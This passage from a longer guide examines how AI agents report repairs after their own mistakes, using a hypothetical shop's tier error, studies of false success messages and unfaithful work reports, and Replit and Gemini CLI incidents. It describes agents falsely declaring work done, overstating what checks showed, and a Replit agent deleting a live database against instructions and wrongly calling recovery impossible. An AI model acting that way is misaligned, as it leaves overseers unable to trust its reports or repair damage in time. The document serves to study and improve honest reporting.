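If the shop's agent had written only "fixed" at 09:52, the message would have been false, because Ben and 36 other customers still had the wrong tier. Not every false message does much damage, however. The argument that this one is especially harmful has five premises:

1. Readers take "fixed" to cover everything the error affected.
2. The agent has usually checked only part of that.
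3. An agent that has just made an error may have a wrong picture of the system, and that picture also determines what it repairs and checks.
4. Readers who believe a repair is complete stop looking for damage.
5. Damage costs more to put right the later somebody finds it.

Together, these premises imply that saying "fixed" discourages people from looking for damage when the agent has probably missed some and it is still easy to find. The word may be harmless in the exceptional cases where one of the premises doesn't hold.

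### How much readers take "fixed" to cover

People often use "fixed" loosely. When a plumber says a tap is fixed, she means it no longer drips, and nobody assumes she has inspected every pipe in the house. By the same standard, the shop's staff should take the agent to mean only that it has dealt with the obvious problem.

The plumber can use "fixed" loosely because her customer knows what was wrong and can turn the tap to check. The shop's staff asked for 40 corrections and may not know that the agent changed 1,200 rows, so they cannot work out what "fixed" should cover. Readers may also interpret it differently, with a developer thinking of the tier table and the marketing manager thinking of the report she opened at 10:15.

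The premise fails when agent and reader have already agreed what the word covers, as with the 15 checks in *InfraBench*.

### How much the agent has checked

Coding agents nearly always test their work, but their tests may do little to make a claim of "done" more reliable. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models long series of programming requests and ran hidden tests after each one. The agents ran their own tests before 97% of submissions. Submissions that passed the agent's own tests still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

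More than 90% of those submissions were correct, so one could argue that "fixed" is a useful claim even when the agent checked only part of the work.

An agent can reasonably say "done" after an ordinary task, but that claim is less likely to be true after a repair. In *Incident-Arena*, only about 40% of the repairs that agents declared complete passed every check. People who use an agent daily learn from routine work that its claims are usually true, and they may trust its claims about repairs just as much. The agent uses the same word in both cases, so its wording doesn't warn them of the difference.

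### How an error can distort its own repair

Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case from July 2025. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a place that did not exist, which destroyed them. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and declared this stage of the work complete.

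A successful move would also have left an empty folder, so the check could not distinguish a successful move from a failed one. When the user asked the agent to reverse the move, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that the failures that cause an agent's error also corrupt its attempt at repair. His account is second-hand, and the user's original post is no longer online.

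Some errors, however, are slips. Suppose the shop's agent knew which 40 customers to update but accidentally left one condition out of its filter. It understood the system, so once it rereads the command, it knows which rows it changed and may be better placed than anyone else to repair the damage. But if it wrote the broad filter because it misunderstood how the shop stores tiers, the same misunderstanding may cause it to misjudge the extent of the damage.

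Agents cannot reliably tell when they are wrong. Cuadron and Gupta asked each of the ten models to judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, without knowing which model had written them. The models were right 53% of the time, and they judged their own code poorly too. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Starting a new conversation does not necessarily help either. Cuadron and Gupta restarted three of the models in new conversations on code that contained an undetected mistake. The next request failed about as often as before for two models, and 4 percentage points more often for the third. If the wrong picture had existed only in the old conversation, a restart should have removed it, so a model can apparently also get a wrong picture from the damaged system itself.

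In one run, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators, small wrappers that alter what a function does. It searched the project's history for earlier behaviour to preserve and saw that the latest change had added the decorators. It concluded that there was nothing to preserve and redesigned them, which broke its own work from an earlier conversation.

### Whether readers stop checking

An unqualified claim of "fixed" may make no difference to some readers. Careful operators check a repair whatever the agent tells them, and a company whose live database has just disappeared is unlikely to trust the claim without checking.

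But even careful operators have limited time, so they check where they expect to find problems, and a confident report can move their attention elsewhere. Many errors are also harder to notice than a deleted database. If the shop's staff never noticed the wrong tiers, they may first learn of the incident from the agent's message, and they may take "fixed" to mean that it is over.

The reader may also be a program. The AI judges in Advani's experiments rated false successes as more likely to be complete than honest failures. In many systems, one agent starts from another's report and may have no instruction to doubt it.

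### Why late discovery costs more

Suppose the shop deletes its change log after 30 days. Until then, one query can find the 37 lost promotions. After that, somebody has to work out the correct tiers from old orders. At 37 overcharged orders a week, the shop will owe 296 refunds after eight weeks. If it also uses the tiers to decide who gets a bonus, it will have to correct those decisions too.

Some residue, like the wrong tiers in the shop's cache, clears by itself instead of becoming harder to repair, so waiting can be the easiest way to fix it.

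Even so, temporary damage can have lasting effects, such as orders placed at the wrong price. A reader who sees only "fixed" also cannot tell whether any remaining damage is temporary.

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, only 14% to 33% of the hidden tests that failed during a series ever passed again, depending on the model. Most of those repairs came within one or two requests of the failure, so a mistake that lasted longer than that was likely to remain.

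### What a skipped check costs

A reader can make a reasonable decision and still lose money. To use invented figures, suppose a repair has a 5% chance of leaving damage that would cost $2,000 to fix if found now and $20,000 if found late. A check that would certainly find the damage costs $200.

Finding the damage now instead of later saves $18,000, so the expected saving is

0.05 × $18,000 = $900.

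This is more than the $200 the check costs, so the check is worth doing and leaves the shop $700 better off on average. Now suppose that a reader sees "fixed" and comes to believe that the chance of damage is only 0.5%. The expected saving appears to be

0.005 × $18,000 = $90,

and the reader skips the check. Over 100 such repairs, checking every time would cost $20,000 and avoid about $90,000 of extra damage.

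More generally, let p be the chance that damage remains, E the cost if somebody finds it early, L the cost if somebody finds it late, and c the cost of the check. The check is worth doing if

p × (L − E) > c.

With these figures, the check pays for itself whenever p is above about 1.1%. The word "fixed" therefore does harm only if it moves the reader's estimate from above that threshold to below it. A sceptical operator whose estimate falls from 5% to 2% will still check. If late discovery cost $3,000 instead of $20,000, the expected saving would be only $50, too little to justify the check even with an accurate estimate of 5%.

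Suppose an agent writes "fixed" after every complete repair and 92% of incomplete ones, the rate at which agents in *Incident-Arena* declared partial repairs complete. If the reader initially puts the chance of remaining damage at 5%, then by Bayes' rule "fixed" should lower that estimate only to 4.6%. Lowering it to 0.5% would be justified only if the agent wrote "fixed" after fewer than one in ten incomplete repairs. The harm therefore comes from readers treating "fixed" as stronger evidence than it is.

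### When an agent continues from a false success message

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when an agent's history and the actual state of a system disagree. In one experiment, they ran GPT-5.5 on 65 kinds of task in AppWorld, the simulated set of personal apps, and froze each run as soon as the model first changed data successfully.

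They then varied the message in the history and the state of the database independently. The message was either the app's original success message or an error saying that the operation had not taken effect and no data had changed. The database either contained the change or had been restored to its state before the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each of the four combinations twice, for 1,040 runs in total. AppWorld's test determined whether the whole task succeeded.

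| Message in the agent's history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

When the change was missing, a false success message lowered the success rate from 45% to 28%, a loss of 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 25). The agents repeated the missing step in 53% of these runs, so they did not always trust the message. In the rest they did not repeat the step, and later steps may have depended on it.

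A false failure message also lowered the success rate, from 49% to 38%, when the change was present. In the tasks where the frozen step had added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact copy in 51% of runs with the false failure message, compared with 4% when the message was true. If the record is a payment, the customer pays twice. The false success message lowered the success rate more on average, but the intervals for the two losses overlap, so the experiment does not establish that it is the worse error.

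Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the test with six more models. In seven of the eight models tested, the effect of a success message clearly depended on whether the change was present. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. One weakness of the test is that only the failure message included a statement that no data had changed, so the two messages differed in more than their truth. The researchers also created the disagreement themselves, so the results show how much harm a false message does but not how often one occurs.

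Their other experiment used mistakes that agents had made themselves. On AgentCE-Bench, an agent fills a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from different versions of each run's history. They measured what share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares ended up correct.

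That share was 50% with the original history. It fell to 44% when the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value, although the grid still held the wrong one. It rose to 66% when they instead left the mistake visible and added a truthful note that identified it and gave the correct value. A neutral note of the same length made no clear difference.

The rewritten history contained the right answer, but it also implied that the square needed no more work. That implication cannot fully explain the loss, because most of it occurred in other squares. Pakhomov and colleagues do not know why.

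This kind of mismatch also arises without any editing. Agents declared 1,074 of the benchmark's 1,350 original runs finished. In 393 of those, the grid held a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set.

### When later work builds on an undetected mistake

Cuadron and Gupta measured the harm over a longer series of tasks in the BOBA experiments. They drew 280 chains of 20 consecutive programming requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects. An agent received each request in a new conversation and worked on the code left after the previous request. The agent never learned the results of the hidden tests.

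When the models worked from the developers' own code, they completed about 95% of single requests. They passed all the hidden tests at the end of only 51% of chains.

To separate the effect of undetected mistakes from that of long chains, Cuadron and Gupta collected requests that agents had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. In one condition, the agent went on to the next request without learning of the failure. In another, a message told it that outside verification had failed, and it had one chance to repair the work before going on. The table shows how often the *next* request failed its own tests.

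| Model | After correct work | After a mistake, agent not told | After a mistake, agent told (all cases) | Told, and repaired the mistake | Told, but did not repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 15.1% | 5.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 17.7% | 5.1% | 28.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 18.7% | 3.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | 24.7% | 12.4% | 30.0% |
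| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 8.5% | 31.1% |

After an agent repaired the mistake, the next request failed about as rarely as it did after correct work. When the mistake remained, the next request failed 23% to 31% of the time. These two groups are not strictly comparable, because the repaired mistakes may have been in easier projects. The "all cases" column avoids this problem by including every mistake, repaired or not. Compared with saying nothing, sending the message and giving the agent a chance to repair the mistake lowered the failure rate by 6 to 11 percentage points.

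Some of the failures after a mistake occur because hard requests tend to come together. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave three of the models the same next requests but started them from the developers' correct code. The models failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than when they started from the agents' broken code, although the interval for Claude Fable 5 includes zero. Mistakes also seem to accumulate. Fable 5 failed 8% of requests when the code had no known mistakes and 92% when it had five or more, though runs with that many mistakes were already going badly.

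The requests in BOBA were for new features, and no agent had to clean up damage it had caused, but the mechanism should still apply to repairs. An agent that repairs a database table incorrectly and reports "fixed" leaves the next agent in much the same position as the agents that learned nothing.

Replacing a false "done" with only "this failed" recovers just part of the loss. The five models repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes after this message. When the message also named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% instead of 30%, and Kimi K3 improved by a similar amount. In a further test on AgentCE-Bench, Pakhomov and colleagues found no clear benefit from a note that showed which entry was wrong but didn't give the correct one.

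### The opposite error in the Replit case

An agent can also be too pessimistic. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

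Lemkin asked whether he could roll the database back. PC Gamer reported that the agent told him the deletion was irreversible because its command had dropped the existing tables. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post that the agent had called a rollback impossible but "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which may mean only that Lemkin started the rollback himself.

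The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation at the time described a rollback that covered "any database changes". According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. It therefore had no good basis for saying "impossible", though "I don't know of a way to restore this" would have been accurate. SaaStr reports that Replit has since given its agent access to the documentation.

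Lemkin tried the rollback despite the agent's answer, which supports the objection that careful operators check anyway. But SaaStr writes that the false claim "nearly prevented data recovery", and others repeated the claim. Analytics India Magazine reported that there was no way to reverse the operation. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with a summary labeled as AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss".

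### Which false claims are worse

Like "fixed", "impossible to restore" implies that nobody needs to do anything more. "Not restored yet" leaves the matter open, so even if it is wrong, the reader has a reason to look again and may discover the mistake.

| False claim | What a reader who believes it may do | When it costs most |
|---|---|---|
| "Fixed" | stop looking for damage | the damage is hidden and people build on it |
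| "Not fixed" | check again, or repair again | a second repair or a repeated action does damage |
| "Impossible to restore" | give up on recovery | a usable copy exists but will soon expire |

A mistaken "not fixed" usually costs little if the reader responds only by checking. Using the earlier figures, suppose the true chance of damage is 0.5% but the report leads the reader to believe it is 5%. The reader pays $200 for a check worth $90 and loses $110. When a mistaken "fixed" leads a reader to skip a needed check, the loss is $700.

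Unnecessary repairs are often harmless too. Cuadron and Gupta sent two models false alarms about correct work, and in about 98% of cases the work still passed after the agent tried to repair it. False alarms on one in ten correct submissions lowered the completion rate by at most 2 percentage points. When half of correct submissions triggered an alarm, most of the benefit of the true alarms disappeared, and needless repairs took up about a third of the agents' work.

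A false "not fixed" can do more harm than a false "fixed" when people respond to it by doing something dangerous, such as reloading an old snapshot over a sound table. Similarly, a false "not done" can lead someone to repeat a payment, message or deletion, which can be worse than wrongly believing it was done. The agent should establish what happened before anyone tries again.

Wrongly saying that recovery is impossible can be the most harmful of the three mistakes, because the reader may lose everything a recovery would have saved. Suppose the lost data is worth $50,000 and a safe attempt to restore it costs $100. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 0.2%, so an agent needs very strong evidence to discourage it. Delay makes the mistake worse if the host deletes its backups on a schedule.

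In most other cases, "fixed" is the more harmful error, because nothing in the message prompts anyone to check it. The harm is greatest when the damage doesn't show in normal use, the reader relies on the agent's account, and other people or agents will soon build on the result. A plain "fixed" does no harm when the user can see the whole result at once.

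## How to report what is restored, unchecked and unknown

An agent that avoids the word "fixed" still has to tell the user something. After copying the 02:00 tiers back at 09:52, the shop's agent could write any of these:

- a *scoped claim*, which covers only what the agent restored and how it checked: "All 1,200 tiers match the 02:00 snapshot."
- a *hedge*, which weakens a claim without giving a reason: "The tiers should be fixed now."
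- a *disclaimer*, which warns of unspecified problems: "There may be other issues."

The scoped claim is the most useful to the reader. A staff member can repeat the comparison, and she may remember that the shop promoted some customers after 02:00 and ask what happened to them. She can learn from the hedge that the agent has some doubt, but not what it doubts. The disclaimer would be true of almost any repair.

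Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 repairs are complete. If the agent adds "there may be other issues" to every report, the chance that a given repair is complete is still 70%. A hedge is more informative if the agent uses it selectively. Suppose the agent writes "should be fixed" for 20% of complete repairs and 60% of incomplete ones, and "fixed" for the rest. It then hedges on 140 complete and 180 incomplete repairs, so a hedged repair has about a 44% chance of being complete, compared with 82% for an unhedged one. A reader who knew these rates could use the hedge to decide whether to look for damage, but would still not know where to look.

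### When a passed check does not support the claim

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports that agents had written in real conversations with developers. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The reports covered development work in general, not only repairs.

The researchers separately classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside checks that had passed. The table shows three of these cases, each with a narrower claim the agent could have made instead.

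| The agent's words | What had happened | A possible scoped claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" | The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed the result, but to a different repository from the one the pull request used. | "I pushed the merge to the main repository. I haven't checked that the pull request shows it." |
| "deployed and healthy" | The agent pushed a fix, but the health check covered an older version. | "I pushed the fix. The latest health check is for the previous version." |
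| "should start normally" | A plugin started in a test that used a simulated client. | "The plugin starts with a simulated client. I haven't tried it in the real program." |

Yang and colleagues counted the last claim as overstated even though it contains a hedge. The agent had also assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, although the test never used the real services. When the user immediately tried the plugin, it hung.

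Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the time users spent reading and testing. Some cases took far longer, so the means were 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes. All these users had noticed a problem, so the study cannot measure the effects of false claims that went unnoticed.

### What a repair report should contain

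The reader first needs to know what the agent changed by mistake, because she may not have seen it happen. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it delivers. A developer who reviews only the code would miss a package the agent installed or a setting it changed on her computer.

The agent should then state what it restored and to what point in time. If it says only "I put the file back", the reader has to guess whether she has this morning's version or last week's.

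When describing a check, the agent should say what it compared, with what, and when. Luo and colleagues found that agents' own checks miss many errors, so "I checked it" is weak evidence by itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends taking the evidence from the system that owns the state. An agent's current context may contain old tool output and summaries of earlier attempts, so a message that accurately reflects that context can still be false. For the shop's emails, the agent should cite the mail server's log instead of its own list of commands. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that tests an AI generates together with the code are not independent evidence, so the agent should also say if it wrote the test itself.

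The agent should list the damage it knows remains, with names and numbers where it has them. It should also distinguish what it has not checked from what it cannot check, because the user can ask it to look at the search index if it hasn't yet, but somebody else must look at payment records it can't access. If the report doesn't mention prices, the user can't tell whether the agent found no wrong prices or didn't look at them.

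Some effects cannot be undone, such as an email that customers have read. The agent should list these effects and any compensation it can offer. It should call a repair impossible only if it has good grounds, which the Replit agent lacked.

Finally, the report should list every deadline after which the damage will be harder to repair, such as the date a backup expires or the hour a scheduled job will use the bad data. If a deadline is close, the agent should put it first in the message.

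### Three reports on the same repair

Suppose that by 10:05 the shop's agent has compared all 1,200 tiers with the snapshot and read the mail server's log. It cannot read the change log or payment records, and it has no permission to clear the website's cache.

An overconfident report might read:

> I made an error in the tier update but have fixed it. All customer tiers are restored and everything is working normally.

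An over-hedged report might read:

> I tried to restore the customer tiers after a possible problem with the update. They should now be correct, but I can't guarantee it. Some data may be out of date, and other systems may be affected. I recommend checking everything carefully before you rely on it.

A well-scoped report might read:

> At 09:40 I changed the tiers of 1,200 customers instead of the 40 you listed, and I have only partly repaired this. Could you save a copy of the website's cache now, then clear it? Until 10:52 it may show customers the wrong discount. Could you also ask someone with access to the change log today to list every tier change between 02:00 and 09:52, apart from mine? Those customers may now have the wrong tier. The log keeps entries for 30 days. At 09:52 I restored the tiers from the 02:00 snapshot, and all 1,200 match it, but I haven't made your 40 corrections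 yet. The mail server's log shows that 212 customers received an email with a wrong tier. I can't recall those emails, but I can send a correction once the tiers are right. The 09:45 marketing report also contains wrong tiers, so it shouldn't be used. I can't see what customers paid or whether anyone has used that report. I checked only the tier table and the mail log.

| The reader's question | Overconfident | Over-hedged | Well scoped |
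|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | "an error" | "a possible issue" | the agent changed 1,200 tiers instead of 40 |
| What is restored? | "all customer tiers" | tiers that "should" be correct | the tiers as they were at 02:00 |
| How did the agent check? | no answer | no answer | it compared all 1,200 with the snapshot |
| What is still wrong? | nothing | "some data may be out of date" | later tier changes, the 40 corrections, the marketing report |
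| What is unchecked? | no answer | "other systems" | payments, use of the marketing report, everything outside the tier table and mail log |
| What cannot be undone? | no answer | no answer | 212 emails |
| What must I do, and when? | nothing | check everything | save and clear the cache now; get the list of changes today |

The over-hedged report is also inaccurate, even though it looks careful. The agent knew it had made an error, so "a possible issue" understates what happened. It also knew that all the tiers matched the snapshot and that 212 wrong emails had gone out, but it told the reader neither. Anyone who followed the advice to check everything would have to repeat the agent's investigation.

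The agent doesn't know about Ben or the number 37, so the well-scoped report doesn't mention them. It gives the period in which the shop promoted Ben and names the record that will show his promotion. The period ends at 09:52, when the repair overwrote Dev's promotion, not at 09:40, when the error occurred. The report also asks for the cache to be copied before it is cleared, because the cache is the best evidence of who saw a wrong discount.

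This report is much longer than the other two, but the most urgent information comes first, ending with the numbered requests. The rest is for people who want to check the repair. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, experienced developers prefer to inspect low-level details, while novices may rely on plain explanations and visible results.

### When a number helps

Counts are useful when they come from a real check. The shop can plan a correction if the agent reports that 212 customers need one, but not if it reports only "some customers". If the agent checked a sample, it should give the sample's size, as in "no errors in 100 randomly chosen rows".

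A percentage can obscure the harm that remains after a repair. 1,163 of the 1,200 tiers match the pre-error state, so the agent could report that the table is "97% restored". A reader might take this to mean that 97% of the rows are right or that there is a 97% chance that all of them are. Either way, she doesn't learn that 37 customers are paying too much.

The probability that a repair is complete can help a reader decide whether another check is worth doing, if the agent has a basis for it. In its design guidance, Microsoft includes "I am 60% confident that…" among the phrases an AI system might use, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with actual users. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If an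 agent guesses the probability after a difficult repair, its figure is therefore likely to be too high.

Two equal probabilities can also rest on very different evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, therefore uses two terms. *Likelihood* is the probability of an outcome, and *confidence* is a judgement, from very low to very high, of how well the evidence supports a finding. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets the rules for both. Confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, according to *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*, a summary from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT). It also reflects how far scientists agree (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022, *Confidence levels and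 likelihood terms in IPCC reports*).

The IPCC adopted this guidance partly because its working groups had been inconsistent. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) records that one group had mostly used likelihood while another had combined it with confidence.

The same distinction applies to repairs. Suppose two agents each report a 3% chance that damage remains. One found damage after 10 of 300 similar repairs, and the other after 1 of 30. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.6% to 6% for the first agent and 0.1% to 17% for the second, so the second agent's estimate could easily change as it checks more repairs.

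The shop's staff won't know the IPCC's scales, so the agent should give its reasons instead of a confidence level. It could write, "Probably nobody has used the marketing report, because it has been available for only 20 minutes, but I can't see who has opened it." The staff would then know to ask the marketing team.

### Status words from incident reports

Companies that run online services often describe an incident as "investigating", "identified", "monitoring" or "resolved". Spectate, a status-page service, defines "monitoring" in its documentation as having implemented a fix but not yet verified it. StatusGator, a similar service, defines "monitoring" as confirming stability after a fix, and "resolved" as having fully resolved the incident and restored service. In GitLab's *Handling Incidents*, "resolved" means "everything is good to go". These lists have no separate stage for "mitigated",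 but yipyap, a small incident tool, includes "mitigation applied" in its documentation's definition of "monitoring".

An agent could use these words if it kept the stages apart.

| Status | When the shop's agent could use it |
|---|---|
| identified | it knows the cause and is still repairing the tiers |
| mitigated | it has suspended tier discounts so that nobody pays a wrong price, but the tiers are still wrong |
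| monitoring | it has corrected every tier and is waiting for the cache to expire and the overnight jobs to run |
| resolved | the repair has passed every check that the shop set in advance |

By these definitions, the right word at 10:05 is "identified", because some tiers are still wrong.

A status word gives the stage of a repair but not the evidence for it. OpenAI's *High error rates on DALLE API and Labs generations* (2023) moves from "monitoring" at 22:42 to "resolved" at 22:49 without describing what the company had observed. Seven minutes may be enough to check an error rate that engineers can watch live, but it would be too short for the shop's one-hour cache. "Resolved" can also describe the service but not the data. In 2018, GitHub returned its status to green while its staff still had stranded writes to sort out.

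The agent should say what it is waiting for and when it will check again. For example, it could write, "I'm monitoring this until 08:00 tomorrow, when I'll compare the tiers again after the overnight jobs."

### How readers respond to expressed uncertainty

In a September 2023 experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In one group, half of those answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

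| | No hedges | First-person hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Participant gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |

Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear, but" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

The researchers had assigned the hedges without regard to whether an answer was right, so the hedges contained no information about it. They could still help because the system was wrong so often that extra doubt tended to pay off. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If these effects held for a system that is right with probability *a*, random hedging would help only when

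8.4 × (1 − a) > 3.0 × a,

which means when *a* is below about 74%. The estimates behind this threshold are exploratory and uncertain. Taken at face value, they suggest that indiscriminate hedging would help after repairs like those in *Incident-Arena*, of which only about 40% passed, and would do harm after routine coding tasks, of which more than 90% succeed.

Hedges help more when they match the model's actual doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from three now-old models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants rated a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The models' internal probabilities ranked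 the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out information the models had. When the researchers kept only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates improved, but participants' own answers did not become more accurate.

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at spotting wrong answers. A long account of everything an agent did after an error could have the same effect, so the agent should include only details that help the reader check the repair or act.

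More detailed warnings can even reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical answers from GPT-4o-mini. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. With word-level uncertainty, participants agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time instead of 67.4%. With step-level uncertainty, the estimated chance that they opened a source link fell from 55.7% to 31.8%. No format clearly changed accuracy. The researchers also calculated and displayed the uncertainty differently in each format, so the level of detail may not be the only cause. But readers may treat a careful breakdown of doubts as a sign that somebody has already done the checking. The shop's report is meant to avoid this by listing specific actions for the reader instead of rating each statement.

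Two studies of agents suggest that better information does not guarantee better oversight. In one of them, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The interface is more like a scoped report than a hedge, although participants were checking answers to questions, not repairs.

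In the other study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote programs with an agent. The instructions explained that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, in effect a disclaimer. Participants still resolved only 28 of 71 defects that passed those checks. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't resolve the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. No group worked without the explanation, so it may have helped a little, but it was clearly not enough.

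People were more alert right after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the order of the tasks varied. If the pattern holds for repairs, the agent should ask for the most important checks in the message that reports the error, because people may pay less attention to a reminder after a day of normal work.

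None of these experiments compared a scoped claim with a hedge or a plain "fixed" after a repair. The argument for scoped claims rests mainly on the information they contain, and researchers have not yet measured how well readers use it.

### Objections to scoped reports

Readers soon learn to skip caveats that appear in every message, so agents have good reason to leave out disclaimers and to limit what a scoped report contains. Yang and colleagues built an automatic detector of unsupported claims, which once flagged a report that installing packages had created a certain file. Human annotators accepted the claim because the installation had succeeded and normally creates that file. An agent that noted every such missing confirmation would make the serious gaps hard to find. Agents should also explain what is at stake, because people often verify outputs that matter to them and accept minor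 ones unchecked, as *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found among 192 participants. For example, "Customers may pay the wrong price" gives staff a better reason to act than "the cache may be stale".

Many users want a yes or a no, and vague answers can put them off. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, and one called it "very non-committal". But an agent can give a definite answer to a definite question. If a user asks "Can we use the tier table for today's orders?", the agent can answer "No, not until someone has checked the change log." If the user asks at 10:05 whether everything is fixed, the answer is also "no".

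A caveat can look like an attempt to shift the blame, and a few of Kim's participants thought the AI hedged to avoid responsibility for mistakes. That suspicion is fair when an agent writes "Please check everything carefully", because the agent is handing its work to the user and blaming her for anything she misses. The agent should begin by admitting its own mistake. It should also do every check it safely can, ask the user only for what it can't do, and explain why. Even then, the user is left with work she did not cause, however the report is worded.

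An agent can describe the limits of its search even when it doesn't know what damage remains. If it writes "I checked only the tier table and the mail log", the reader knows that everything else is unchecked, including places the agent forgot. The agent also knew that its snapshot dated from 02:00, so it could report a gap in the data without knowing which customers were affected. This doesn't help if the agent is wrong about what it checked, so evidence of the checks should come from the system itself.

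### When "fixed" is enough

A plain "fixed" is enough when the repair has passed every check agreed in advance, or when the agent's check covered everything the error could have affected. A longer report would waste the reader's time. A private file meets the second condition if it matches its earlier version and no other person or program has read it.

The same repair needs more explanation if another program reads the file automatically. Suppose the file holds a website's settings, the site reloads them every 30 seconds, and the agent restores the file after a minute. The site may have run on the wrong settings for part of that minute, and restoring the file does not undo whatever happened in that time.

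### Correcting a report later

Suppose that at 11:20 the shop's agent discovers another piece of residue. The customer-service agent saved some wrong tiers in its notes at 09:45 and has since quoted them to nine customers. The shop's agent could write:

> This adds to my 10:05 report. The customer-service agent quoted wrong tiers to nine customers between 09:45 and 11:15. I have deleted the wrong notes. Could you please contact the customers on the attached list?

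The reader learns which report the message changes, what is new, how long the problem lasted and what she should do. If the 10:05 report was the well-scoped one, the new message adds to it without contradicting it, because the agent had said it checked only the tier table and the mail log. An agent that had reported everything working normally would now have to withdraw that claim, and the reader would have reason to doubt its other claims.

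An agent has to correct a wrong statement everywhere it appears, and should send the correction to everyone who received the original report, including other agents. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a project had 14 pending tasks when it had 10. The project's status file contained the same wrong number, so the agent had to deliver a corrected file as well as answer the user.

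The report should also leave the original mistake visible, because agents in experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues did worse when a mistake was hidden from their history. The IPCC (2018) plans for mistakes with a formal protocol for possible errors in its reports, and uptimepage's *Incident management*, the manual of a small incident tool, describes how to reopen an incident.

An agent may have stopped running by the time somebody finds more damage. The shop should therefore store each repair report with a list of its recipients and the evidence behind it, so that a person or another agent can correct it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends that when work is unfinished, a later process should receive a state it can inspect, not just a declaration that the task is complete.

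## How accurate repair reports can be measured and trained

In normal use, nobody can fully check a repair report, because nobody can see how things would stand if the error had never happened. A tester can find out in a simulated shop, where she controls every order and message and can run the same morning twice, once with the agent's error and once without it. The test below combines steps from several experiments, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole.

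### A claim-by-claim test

1. *Build a system that can be saved and reloaded.* Record how it behaves when it is healthy. Fu and colleagues measured this before any agent started work, so the results could not influence the pass marks.
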